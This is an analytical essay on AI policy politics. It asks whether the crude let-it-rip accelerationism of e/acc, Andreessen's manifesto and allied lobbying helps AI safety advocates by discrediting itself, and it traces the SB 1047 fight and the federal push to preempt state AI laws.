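# Whether reckless AI accelerationism helps AI safety by discrediting itself

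## The let-it-rip stance and the argument that it helps its opponents

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. It began as a research field and has also become a political cause, whose advocates ask governments to regulate the companies that build the most capable models. Its most extreme opponents hold the let-it-rip stance, the view that companies should build and deploy AI as fast as they can, with little or no regulation. An accelerationist is a person or group that holds this stance or campaigns for something close to it. The best-known label for the stance is e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, an online movement that started in 2022.

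Some people who worry about AI argue that crude accelerationists help AI safety by turning the public and policymakers against reckless development. They think that the cruder the accelerationists are, the more sensible modest safety rules look. If this discrediting argument is right, safety advocates might do well to leave the loudest accelerationists alone, or even help them find an audience. But following that advice would leave AI policy to the people least worried about the risks if the argument turned out to be wrong.

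### Why accelerationists want speed

The word "accelerationist" has spread well beyond e/acc. Fortune (2025) called the July 2025 ceremony where President Donald Trump signed his AI policy a "victory lap" for accelerationists, and called David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, their leader in Washington. But some people who take the label do not want to let it rip. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argued for a slower, steadier pace, saying it would lead to advanced AI sooner. Accelerationists like Rao alarm nobody, so the discrediting argument does not apply to them.

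Gage (2026) summarizes the political form of the stance in *The AI factions*, where she describes the network around Leading the Future, the accelerationists' main super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). According to Gage, its backers believe that AI means abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

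The case from abundance is mostly about people alive now. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, supports accelerating AI for near-term gains such as prosperity and a greater variety of products. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, object that a small risk of ruining billions of years should outweigh such gains. The post replies that nobody can predict such distant effects with any confidence, and that people discount them in almost every other area of life. On this view, delay deprives living people of these gains for a benefit nobody can estimate.

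Accelerationists do not necessarily think AI is safe. In a comment on *Winning the power to lose*, Adam Kaufman pointed out that people who agree about the danger can still choose differently. Some, Kaufman wrote, would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that does what humans want, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Another commenter, Knight Lee, thought that accelerationists nonetheless tend strongly to give low odds of doom. Lee also mentioned the selfish hope that transformative AI arrives before one dies of old age, but thought this motive was much weaker now that people expect such AI soon anyway.

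Competition with China makes speed a matter of national security. Sacks told an Amazon Web Services summit that "You can't just regulate your way" to winning the AI race, and warned against a "fear-based" approach, according to The Daily Wire's *White House AI Czar Warns Against Regulation*. By January 2026 he was saying that the United States could lose the race through "pessimism", as Bove reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026). Anyone who accepts this premise will see even a light rule as a burden on American companies that their Chinese rivals don't share.

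Distrust of regulators comes from the record of past technologies and from suspicion about who benefits. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, argues that societies often overregulate new technologies, and so expects a strong response to AI even if effective altruists do nothing. The suspicion is that if AI is dangerous, governments will trust only a few big, well-connected companies with it and shut everyone else out. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular of the cynical stories about safety warnings and rejects it. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge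 of bad faith, but it leaves open whether a rule proposed in good faith might still favor large firms.

By the autumn of 2026 the stance had hardened. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a hostile but detailed report, Johnston (2026) found Twitter accounts calling for AI to stay unregulated and unmonitored and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

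### Five links

According to the discrediting argument, the let-it-rip stance helps moderate safety proposals. These are limited rules for AI developers, such as duties to publish safety plans, report incidents or admit outside auditors. They don't include a pause in development or a ban on some kinds of AI. New York's AI safety law is one example. The policy writer Anton Leicht calls it moderate, and puts the proposals of Alex Bores, the legislator behind it, well within what many people in the industry would accept.

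Between an accelerationist's outburst and a moderate law lie five links, and the argument fails if any one of them breaks.

1. The public and politicians notice the extreme position. A manifesto that only technologists read discredits nobody.
2. They reject it. They might also shrug, or come to agree.
3. The rejection moves them toward moderate safety proposals. Anger at AI companies can just as well go into blocking a data center, demanding a total ban or voting out an incumbent, and then forgetting the subject.
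4. Policy follows and lasts. A majority in a poll is not a statute, and a later Congress can repeal a statute or a court strike it down.
5. The gain outweighs the harm done meanwhile: the laws that accelerationists blocked, the time lost, the incidents that a rule in force would have prevented.

Even if each link in the argument looks likely, the whole chain may be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four links has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and this doesn't yet account for the harm.

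The argument is also a causal claim, which makes it easy to believe on thin evidence. Suppose accelerationists campaign for a year and the public ends the year more hostile to AI. The campaign may have caused the change, but so may layoffs, electricity bills or a frightening new model, all of which would have come anyway. Measuring the campaign's effect would require comparing that year with the same year without the campaign, which nobody can observe.

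### Tolerating, amplifying, posing

People draw different advice from the argument, and some of it depends on a much stronger version of the argument. The mildest advice is to let accelerationists embarrass themselves rather than spend money or effort fighting them. This can be sound even if the discrediting effect is small, as long as fighting them would achieve little and the resources would be better used elsewhere. It is unsound if opposition would have stopped them from blocking a law.

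Amplifying accelerationists means spreading their most extreme statements to people who would not otherwise have seen them, which goes further than the ordinary political practice of quoting opponents to criticize them. This helps AI safety only if the statements discredit accelerationism, and do so more as the audience grows. That may not happen, because some of the new audience will agree with the statements and the rest may get used to them.

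A safety advocate could go further and pose as an accelerationist, stating the position in a form so extreme that it repels people. This makes the opposing camp look larger, gives its real members arguments they can use, and deceives the public, whose trust a safety movement depends on. If the pose were exposed, it would discredit the safety movement instead of accelerationism. Posing therefore helps only if all five links hold and the pose stays secret.

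### Why this is not the radical flank effect

The discrediting argument resembles a well-known idea about social movements. A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its mainstream, and the radical flank effect is the change, for better or worse, that it causes in support for the moderates on its own side. Will Petillo, whom Hames (2025) interviewed as the onboarding team lead of PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt work on the most advanced models, relies on the favorable form of the idea. Fringe groups, he writes in *Explaining the Joke*, give moderates more room by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to propose. (A commenter answered him with experiments in which extreme protest tactics lowered support for a movement.)

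Accelerationists are extreme opponents of the moderates they supposedly help, so if the Overton window works as Petillo describes, they move it away from what those moderates want. Suppose 0 stands for no rules on AI, 10 stands for a complete ban, and legislators settle halfway between the most extreme positions they hear. With extremes at 2 and 8, they settle at 5. If the safety side's radicals move from 8 to 10, the settlement rises to 6. If the accelerationists instead move from 2 to 0, it falls to 4.

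The discrediting argument therefore depends on legislators and voters treating the position at 0 as a disgrace rather than a bid, so that they drop it from consideration or move away from it. People sometimes react that way, but studies of the radical flank effect, which is the effect of radicals on their own movement's moderates, do not show when. Even a strong effect of this kind would not be evidence that extreme opponents help a movement.

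### Leicht against letting them fail

Leicht has made the fullest case against the tolerant version. He is a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, according to the introduction to his *A Coalition For The Future*, which calls for cooperation between people who disagree about AI. He is hard to place in either camp. In March 2026 his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, published an essay calling a pause in AI "bad policy and worse politics". Two weeks later, in *Failing the Future*, Leicht (2026) criticized the accelerationists, as well as readers who told him to be happy to "let the accelerationists fail" and deal with whoever comes next.

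He conceded to those readers that accelerationists were losing ground. He wrote that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised Bores's profile by targeting him, and that it risked becoming "an incubator for pro-regulation martyrs". Despite their influence in Washington, accelerationists had only reached a stalemate with anti-AI sentiment. Congress had not barred the states from regulating AI, and it had not passed substantive regulation of its own.

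Leicht objects that people who spend years denying that any rule is necessary cannot propose rules of their own, so others will have written the drafts when pressure for regulation finally succeeds. Meanwhile, the least careful companies operate without even minimal limits. Leicht estimates that abilities found only in the most advanced models become widely available about nine months later, and after Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, appeared, he thought seriously harmful misuse before the 2028 presidential election was quite plausible. He also worries about the election itself, because primaries reward the politicians furthest from the center, and moderates who have no record on AI to defend will either join the attack on the technology or lose to those who lead it.

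He expects the accelerationist position to collapse around 2028 and politicians to scramble for answers, either improvising or taking what the radicals offer. He had similarly told an interviewer in *The political economy of AI* that if AI causes major job losses or some other visible harm, the swing back could bring "very restrictive policy". He tells safety advocates that they do not win just because a rival loses, and that "right now, we're all losing."

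*Failing the Future* also cites a piece from the previous fall in which Leicht argued that many people with a stake in AI policy should want the accelerationist project to survive, even if they are less keen on AI than he is. That piece is most likely *The Devil You Know: A second look at the tech right*, which he published in *Threading the Needle* in October 2025.

In one respect, this should trouble a safety advocate less than Leicht suggests. Rules drafted without accelerationists would be a disaster for accelerationists, but a safety advocate may find them attractive. Both sides lose only if the rules are bad, and Leicht gives sensible reasons for predicting that they will be, but no past case. The near-term part of his forecast has held up so far. Democrats won Congress in November 2026 and the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn money into victories, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash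 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). It is still unknown whether the laws that follow will be hasty. Leicht's point about careless companies is harder to answer, because a good law passed in 2029 would not undo the harm from an accident in 2027.

Leicht's own advice suggests one way the discrediting argument could prove partly true. He urges people who favor fast AI to back a fairly broad federal bill after the midterms, with a labor policy and some form of third-party oversight, because he argues that the backlash will otherwise defeat them. He saw a possible first sign of this shift in an OpenAI policy blueprint that proposed large institutional changes, though he acknowledged that it might be just for show. If enough of them took his advice, a moderate safety proposal would pass because accelerationism had become a liability to its supporters, even if public opinion had not changed much.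 He does not expect Leading the Future to change its position, and looks to new donors instead.

### What delay costs: an example with invented numbers

Leicht and his readers disagree partly about arithmetic. In an example with made-up numbers, a federal safety law has a chance of passing in each of two successive two-year Congresses. If it passes, it covers that whole term and stays in force.

Without an accelerationist campaign, the law has a 40% chance of passing in the first Congress and, if it fails there, a 40% chance in the second. Its chance of being in force during the second Congress is therefore 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. If a campaign works as the discrediting argument predicts, the accelerationists get their way at first, and the law's chance of passing in the first Congress drops to 20%. If it fails, the backlash raises its chance in the second to 70%. Its chance of being in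 force during the second Congress is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.3), or 76%.

| | In force, first term | In force, second term | Expected terms of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| With the campaign | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The campaign raises the chance that the law eventually passes by 12 percentage points, but it reduces the expected time that the law protects the public. An observer who looked only at the second Congress would conclude that the accelerationists' campaign had backfired. To break even on expected protection over the two terms, the backlash would have to raise the chance of passage in the second Congress to 80%.

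The discrediting argument does better over a longer period. If a third term is added with no further votes, expected coverage is 1.68 terms without the campaign and 1.72 with it. Counting the second term double, on the theory that AI will be more dangerous by then, gives the same two figures. But the advantage is tiny, and it assumes that a law passed in a backlash is as good as one passed in calm, which is false if Leicht is right about panic. In the three-term version, the advantage disappears if a law from the backlash Congress is just 4% less valuable.

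### The version that relies on disasters

In a darker form of the argument, the damage that follows from the let-it-rip stance discredits it. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, which Petillo wrote as an April Fools' joke, makes a real argument of this kind. It argues that the speed of AI development depends on policy, and policy depends on public opinion, which turns against a technology most sharply after a visible disaster. Nuclear power is statistically safer than fossil fuels, yet it stagnated for decades after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Accelerationists should therefore support safety rules now, because the rules might prevent an accident that would lead to a much longer halt. By the same reasoning, safety advocates should adopt the accelerationists' tactics, because modest rules may prevent the small catastrophes that would have alarmed the public, while development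 continues toward systems whose worst dangers give no clear sign until it is too late.

Petillo disowned the conclusion in the essay itself, pointing to the date and warning that clever schemes in complex systems have unintended and possibly irreversible results. Some readers still agreed with parts of the essay, particularly the advice to accelerationists. He then decided it held enough truth to need a proper answer and wrote *Explaining the Joke*.

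His main reply there is that nobody can count on how the public will respond to a "warning shot", a major and undeniable failure of AI. People will interpret it through stories they already believe. Petillo saw American liberals settling on the view that advanced AI is hype from greedy corporations, and conservatives on the view that it is a prize to win before China does. The longer people hold these stories, the more easily they will fit new evidence into them. An AI disaster could then lead to a rule about one narrow use, or to a bigger military program. Good policy also takes time to write, so advocates who wait for a crisis will have none ready when it comes.

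He adds that delay strengthens the other side, because more companies and workers come to depend on AI as it spreads through the economy. They came to depend on fossil fuels in the same way, and no government could now switch those off overnight, even if everyone agreed that it should. When consequences are this hard to foresee, he would rather people did broadly good things than tried to steer events by doing bad ones.

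The nuclear comparison is also weak because the three accidents all happened at civilian power plants and held back reactors far more than weapons. Governments that see AI as a military asset might likewise respond to an accident by restricting civilian AI more than military AI. This version of the argument also differs morally from the others. When accelerationists merely embarrass themselves, the harm done meanwhile is a side effect that the eventual gain has to outweigh. This version works through the harm itself, so a safety advocate who adopts the plan has to hope that people get hurt badly enough to change policy, but not so badly that policy no longer matters.

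### Did safety advocates build their own opposition?

Some people make the reverse argument, that safety advocates defeat themselves. In their view, attacks from safety advocates turned e/acc from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organized political force. Safety advocates criticized the release of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and many backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The argument is that both gave people who liked technology but had no strong views on AI a reason to join the fight. Its proponents cite e/acc flags that apply "come and take it", an old American slogan of defiance, to AI chips. They also cite libertarians who were roused by SB 1047 after memes had failed to move them.

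The early e/acc movement lends the idea some support. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* portrays it as much clearer about what it opposed, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about what it wanted. Even its name is a jab at effective altruism. Still, people who want the fastest possible progress would have resisted any rule that slowed them down, whoever proposed it and however politely. Even a leading proponent of the mirror-image claim has conceded that he had no evidence others could check, only impressions from knowing both camps. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the safety movement for nearly the opposite fault, being insular and keeping the public out by design. A movement can, however, be quiet with voters and abrasive with programmers at the same time.

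Johnston's study of Twitter comes closest to measuring the effect. He gathered more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack on safety advocates, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after September 8, 2026, when a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that drew 173 million views. So the safety side's moment of greatest attention did provoke its opponents. But Coxon's warning was not an attack on accelerationists, and many of the accounts that answered belonged to an existing network of industry and political groups. Johnston judged that the attacks were "in many ways" working, with the White House joining in. Polls in the same weeks showed the public paying far more attention to AI, and many lawmakers began calling for regulation.

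If provocation builds opposition, safety advocates have a reason to leave accelerationists alone regardless of how foolish accelerationists look. Provocation by accelerationists should likewise build opposition to them. Leicht observed this in the Bores race, where Leading the Future's attacks brought its target donations and led supporters of regulation to unite and spend their own money.

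## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2022 to 2024

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a natural first test of whether reckless accelerationism discredits itself, because its founders argued for unrestrained AI development about as crudely as anyone has, and several observers predicted at the time that this would backfire. The movement grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. Many of the regulars worked at large technology companies and found their employers timid and bureaucratic. In May 2022 one of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis. On a Twitter call that diyhpl.us (2023) transcribed, he recalled that the group had bonded over "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety".

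Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google before starting Extropic, an AI hardware company. Verdon said that friends who worked on powerful technologies kept hearing that they were bad people, and that he wanted an ideology with engineers and builders as its heroes. In *The Automation Race*, Roose described the movement's coming-out party in November 2023, when hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Roose wrote that they thought the right thing to do with AI was to get out of the way and "let it rip".

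The musician Grimes, who played the DJ set that night, had already made a friendly version of the discrediting argument to the founders. "You are freaking people out," she told them in March 2023, adding that they were making people at nonprofits panic and push for government regulation. That same month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI models. The timing fits her warning, but the signatories' stated concern was models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have worried them even without e/acc.

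### What the founders believed

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, Verdon, writing as Beff, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such form, and it spreads because many organisms use up energy faster than one does. Intelligence helps life find more energy. Verdon treats companies and states as larger organisms made up of many people. Capitalism steers resources toward the useful ones, so he calls it a form of intelligence.

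His case against regulation rests on Fisher's theorem of natural selection. As he states it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He argues that regulators suppress variance, using models far too simple for the economy they are trying to steer. He would rather let the market determine what each new technology is good for.

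Even if the universe does favor civilizations that burn more energy, people don't have to want that outcome. A commenter on the post illustrated this with a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. Fisher's theorem doesn't support the argument either, because it describes a population that survives when some of its members fail, and the people Verdon calls alarmists fear a failure that would leave no survivors.

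The most notorious line in the *Notes* is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon wants consciousness to spread to the stars and thinks it will have to move into machines to get there. He cares whether the machines are conscious, but he says nobody needs to worry about unconscious ones because evolution would select against them. He offers no evidence for this. If he is wrong, humanity's successors might experience nothing, which would be a disaster by his own standards.

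Most people who used the label didn't go nearly that far. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, mentioned surveys in December 2023 suggesting that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles would accept humanity's replacement. One defender of Verdon objected that even Verdon expected no massacre, because he trusted markets to favor AI that kept people alive. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* used the label for older enthusiasms such as biotechnology and space expansion, and described its writer as a radical libertarian at heart but more moderate in practice. Others mainly wanted to keep AI open-source. Both Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare.

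Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) treated the milder version as a fashion whose followers had not thought it through. The essay argued that if artificial general intelligence is really coming, racing toward it while preventing anyone from controlling it means racing toward the replacement of humanity. That conclusion may follow, but the argument is politically weak because a politician or investor who wants fast AI can disown Verdon's views on machine successors without giving up any policies.

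### Andreessen's manifesto

The stance reached a far wider audience through Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16, 2023. Andreessen (2023) argued that everything good comes from growth and that technology is the only source of growth without limits. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so slowing it down would lead to deaths. He called deaths that AI could have prevented, had no one stopped it, "a form of murder".

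A section near the end, "The Enemy", drew the most attention. In it, Andreessen said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for teams that handle abuse on online platforms.

He disagreed with Verdon about the future of humanity. He called markets combined with technology possibly "the most pro-human thing there is", wrote that people would always be technology's masters, and hoped for a human population of 50 billion or more. Even so, he listed the accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among his "patron saints" and put "e/acc" in his own Twitter profile. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he was only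 formalizing a position already popular with technology executives and Twitter provocateurs.

The manifesto drew a lot of attention, much of it hostile. In *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, Jones (2023) reported that a Washington Post columnist called it a "self-serving cry for help" and that social media users called it culty and horrifying. Jones compared it with remarks by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who made several of the same points at a conference about a day after Andreessen published. Altman also thought that safety concerns shouldn't stand in the way of releasing new technology and that the world needed abundant intelligence and energy, but his remarks caused far less outcry.

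So the ridicule seems to have discredited Andreessen's tone without discrediting much of his position. It may even have helped Altman by making him sound moderate. That would be a radical flank effect that benefits the accelerationists, the opposite of what the discrediting argument predicts.

### Three predictions of backlash

The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios argued in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* that Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the benefits of AI, but that his list of enemies spoiled it. Sam Bankman-Fried was then on trial for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and witnesses were describing the results of ignoring risk management for the sake of growth. Andreessen's own firm had a written code of ethics, and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust and safety staff. Axios concluded that he "may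 have just done his team a disservice".

The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote the same month that this kind of futurism was "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", and predicted that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Mowshowitz gave the most detailed version in December. He called the e/acc style "almost designed to generate a backlash". Accelerationists often divided people into e/accs and "decels", their word for anyone who wanted to slow down, on the theory that nobody would choose to be a decel. Mowshowitz thought this might work on Twitter, where their opponents were mostly libertarians who loved every technology except unsafe AI, but that in national politics they would face a public that didn't love technology. He added that even the more reasonable e/acc positions were deeply unpopular and would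 meet hostility however anyone presented them.

That last remark predicts trouble for accelerationists, but it also weakens the argument that e/acc helps safety by discrediting itself. If the public dislikes the position however it is worded, crude wording adds little, and people would have turned against fast AI without e/acc. The predictions also had no deadline, so any later hostility to AI can seem to confirm them. The first real chance to test them came in California in 2024.

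### The campaign against SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut those models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill was demanding, but it included no pause or ban. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, plus versions that someone else had spent $10 million or more modifying.

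The California Senate passed the bill almost without opposition. The Nation (2024) reported that some of Silicon Valley's most influential figures then attacked it as the death of innovation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether it would end California's technology industry.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, was the bill's most vocal opponent. In *Lies and deception*, an openly hostile account written before the veto, Lovely described how the firm hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticize it. Much of the dispute was about what the bill required.

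| Opponents' claim | Reply from the bill's defenders |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed hazards (a16z) | The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty, and later only for "reasonable care" |
| A shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (a16z) | The rule covered only models still in the developer's control |
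| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (a letter from startup founders) | Criminal liability applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government |
| The bill would burden startups (a16z) | It was aimed at models costing over $100 million to train |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misrepresented the bill on the same four subjects, which makes Lovely's complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. Lovely also traced how the claims became respectable. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose startup a16z had invested in, repeated the point about open-source AI in an op-ed. Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and a critical letter from other members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter opposing the bill.

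Some objections were stronger than these. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted a critic who warned that developers would be liable indefinitely for whatever hostile users retrained their models to do. That fear might lead a company to stop releasing open models, even though no shutdown rule applied to them. The answer about startups was also incomplete, since a small firm could reach the $10 million threshold by modifying somebody else's model. Experts also disagreed about the bill. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed it, as did Elon Musk, whose support particularly pleased Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter that favored the bill.

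The campaign's main claims sounded little like the manifesto. Andreessen had called risk management part of a campaign against life, but his firm told Californians that a badly written bill would hurt small companies and open-source programmers. A legislator could agree with that without having heard of e/acc. The discrediting argument depends on politicians connecting the reckless version of accelerationism with the policy they are considering, and a competent lobbyist has a strong reason to keep the two apart.

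### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any rule had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

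Newsom gave the accelerationists the veto they wanted but rejected their hands-off position in the same message. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also mentioned more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

It is hard to say how much a16z's campaign contributed to the veto. None of the four disputed claims in the table appears among Newsom's reasons, and his worry about small models would support a broader law than SB 1047. But his stated reasons may not be his real ones. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he knew a16z's lobbyist well. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) emphasized the divisions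 that the bill had exposed within the AI community, and those divisions would have made a veto easier to defend with or without a16z.

### What the ridicule cost

Mockery of the manifesto did accelerationists no obvious harm in 2023 and 2024. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when the manifesto came out, Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and was due to be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum a week later. Schumer may have invited him before reading it, so this is weak evidence on its own. But the next year went the same way. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* said that the industry's prosperous vision of AI had "drowned out" warnings of catastrophe that year.

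Embarrassing factual errors had just as little effect. In November 2023 a16z told President Biden in an open letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their answers, was "resolved". A researcher at Google DeepMind said this went massively against the scientific consensus, and the a16z partner Martin Casado eventually retracted it. Even so, the firm campaigned against SB 1047 the following year, and even Lovely considered the campaign extraordinarily successful. By December 2024 Casado no longer wanted to lead the debate, according to the headline of Brice (2024), *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. He may have been tired of it, but the campaign against SB 1047 had also just succeeded.

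Andreessen never had to disown the Techno-Optimist Manifesto. On January 1, 2026, a16z reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it. By then the firm was backing Leading the Future.

Some people even thought the 2024 backlash had hit the other side. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year, blamed "AI panic" and described the movement behind SB 1047 as a top-down creation of a few billionaires sympathetic to effective altruism. This reading is also partisan, but it fits the veto better than Axios's prediction does.

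The best evidence that accelerationism later hurt its own cause is the attention that the fight over SB 1047 brought to AI safety. Lovely credited a16z's campaign with making a state bill famous, and Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI. Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release on the veto that it had "inspired a national movement". Supporters of a defeated bill often make such claims, but California did pass a lighter safety law in 2025. If the fight helped that law pass, the lobbying against SB 1047 was responsible, and the manifesto's rhetoric probably contributed little.

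### Was e/acc ever big enough to matter?

A more skeptical view is that e/acc could not have discredited anything because it barely existed. In 2026 a contributor to an online forum on AI risk asked whether the movement was real. It seemed to have few notable members besides Verdon, and the three or so adherents the contributor had met held unusual views that didn't match one another. The contributor suspected that e/acc existed mostly in the minds of people who were angry about it and journalists who needed an opponent of AI safety to interview.

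Several replies agreed. One person remembered large e/acc meetups in London that had since stopped, though smaller gatherings continued under other names. Another thought the movement had faded because it gave its members nothing to do except post on Twitter. Others replied that use of the label was a poor measure of how many people thought the risks were small and wanted AI quickly. They included Andreessen, David Sacks and perhaps most of Silicon Valley in that group. These are all impressions, since nobody in the discussion had a count.

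The two sides were mostly talking about different things. The label did shrink, roughly as the writer Alexey Guzey expected in 2023, when he forecast that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. The stance outlasted the label and moved into venture capital, lobbying and then the White House, where its advocates talked about China and startups rather than thermodynamics. Verdon still promotes his movement and his chips. His speaker's biography, Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos*, lists more than $14 million in early funding for Extropic.

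If the skeptics are right about e/acc's size, it fails at the first of the five links, because most voters never heard of it and so could not recoil from it. The obvious remedy would be to publicize it. *The AI Doc*, a recent documentary, did something like that for other reasons, giving Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist. One participant in the 2026 discussion called his ideas "cartoonishly villainous" but advised people to criticize them only when they came up anyway, because the attention might win him followers.

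## The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

Most voters had never heard of e/acc, but in 2025 accelerationists asked Congress to write much of their position into law. Their main demand was preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Governors, unions and senators had to take a side.

They started from a strong position. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump repealed an order by President Biden that required AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Trump also told federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

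A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order but not a state's law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that states had nearly 100 AI laws in the summer of 2025, with nearly 1,000 more pending.

### How the moratorium worked

House Republicans tried to stop these laws with a late addition to Trump's tax and spending bill. The clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, as quoted in Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation*. Existing laws would have become unenforceable, and the clause included no federal rules to replace them.

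The clause took up about 450 words of a huge bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, on a party-line vote. Some members had not noticed the clause. According to PolitiFact, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote afterward, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there."

The Senate had to redesign the ban because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can't use reconciliation for provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws looked like such a provision. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas got around this by requiring states to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible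 for additional funds from a federal broadband program known as BEAD.

Cruz and his opponents disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz said it applied only to a new $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) replied that the text covered the whole $42 billion program. A Senate Commerce Committee analysis gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million in broadband money and had already passed AI laws, including one that made businesses tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. On this reading, Utah couldn't have passed any of that money on to broadband companies until it certified that it was obeying the moratorium, even if it turned down its share of the new $500 million.

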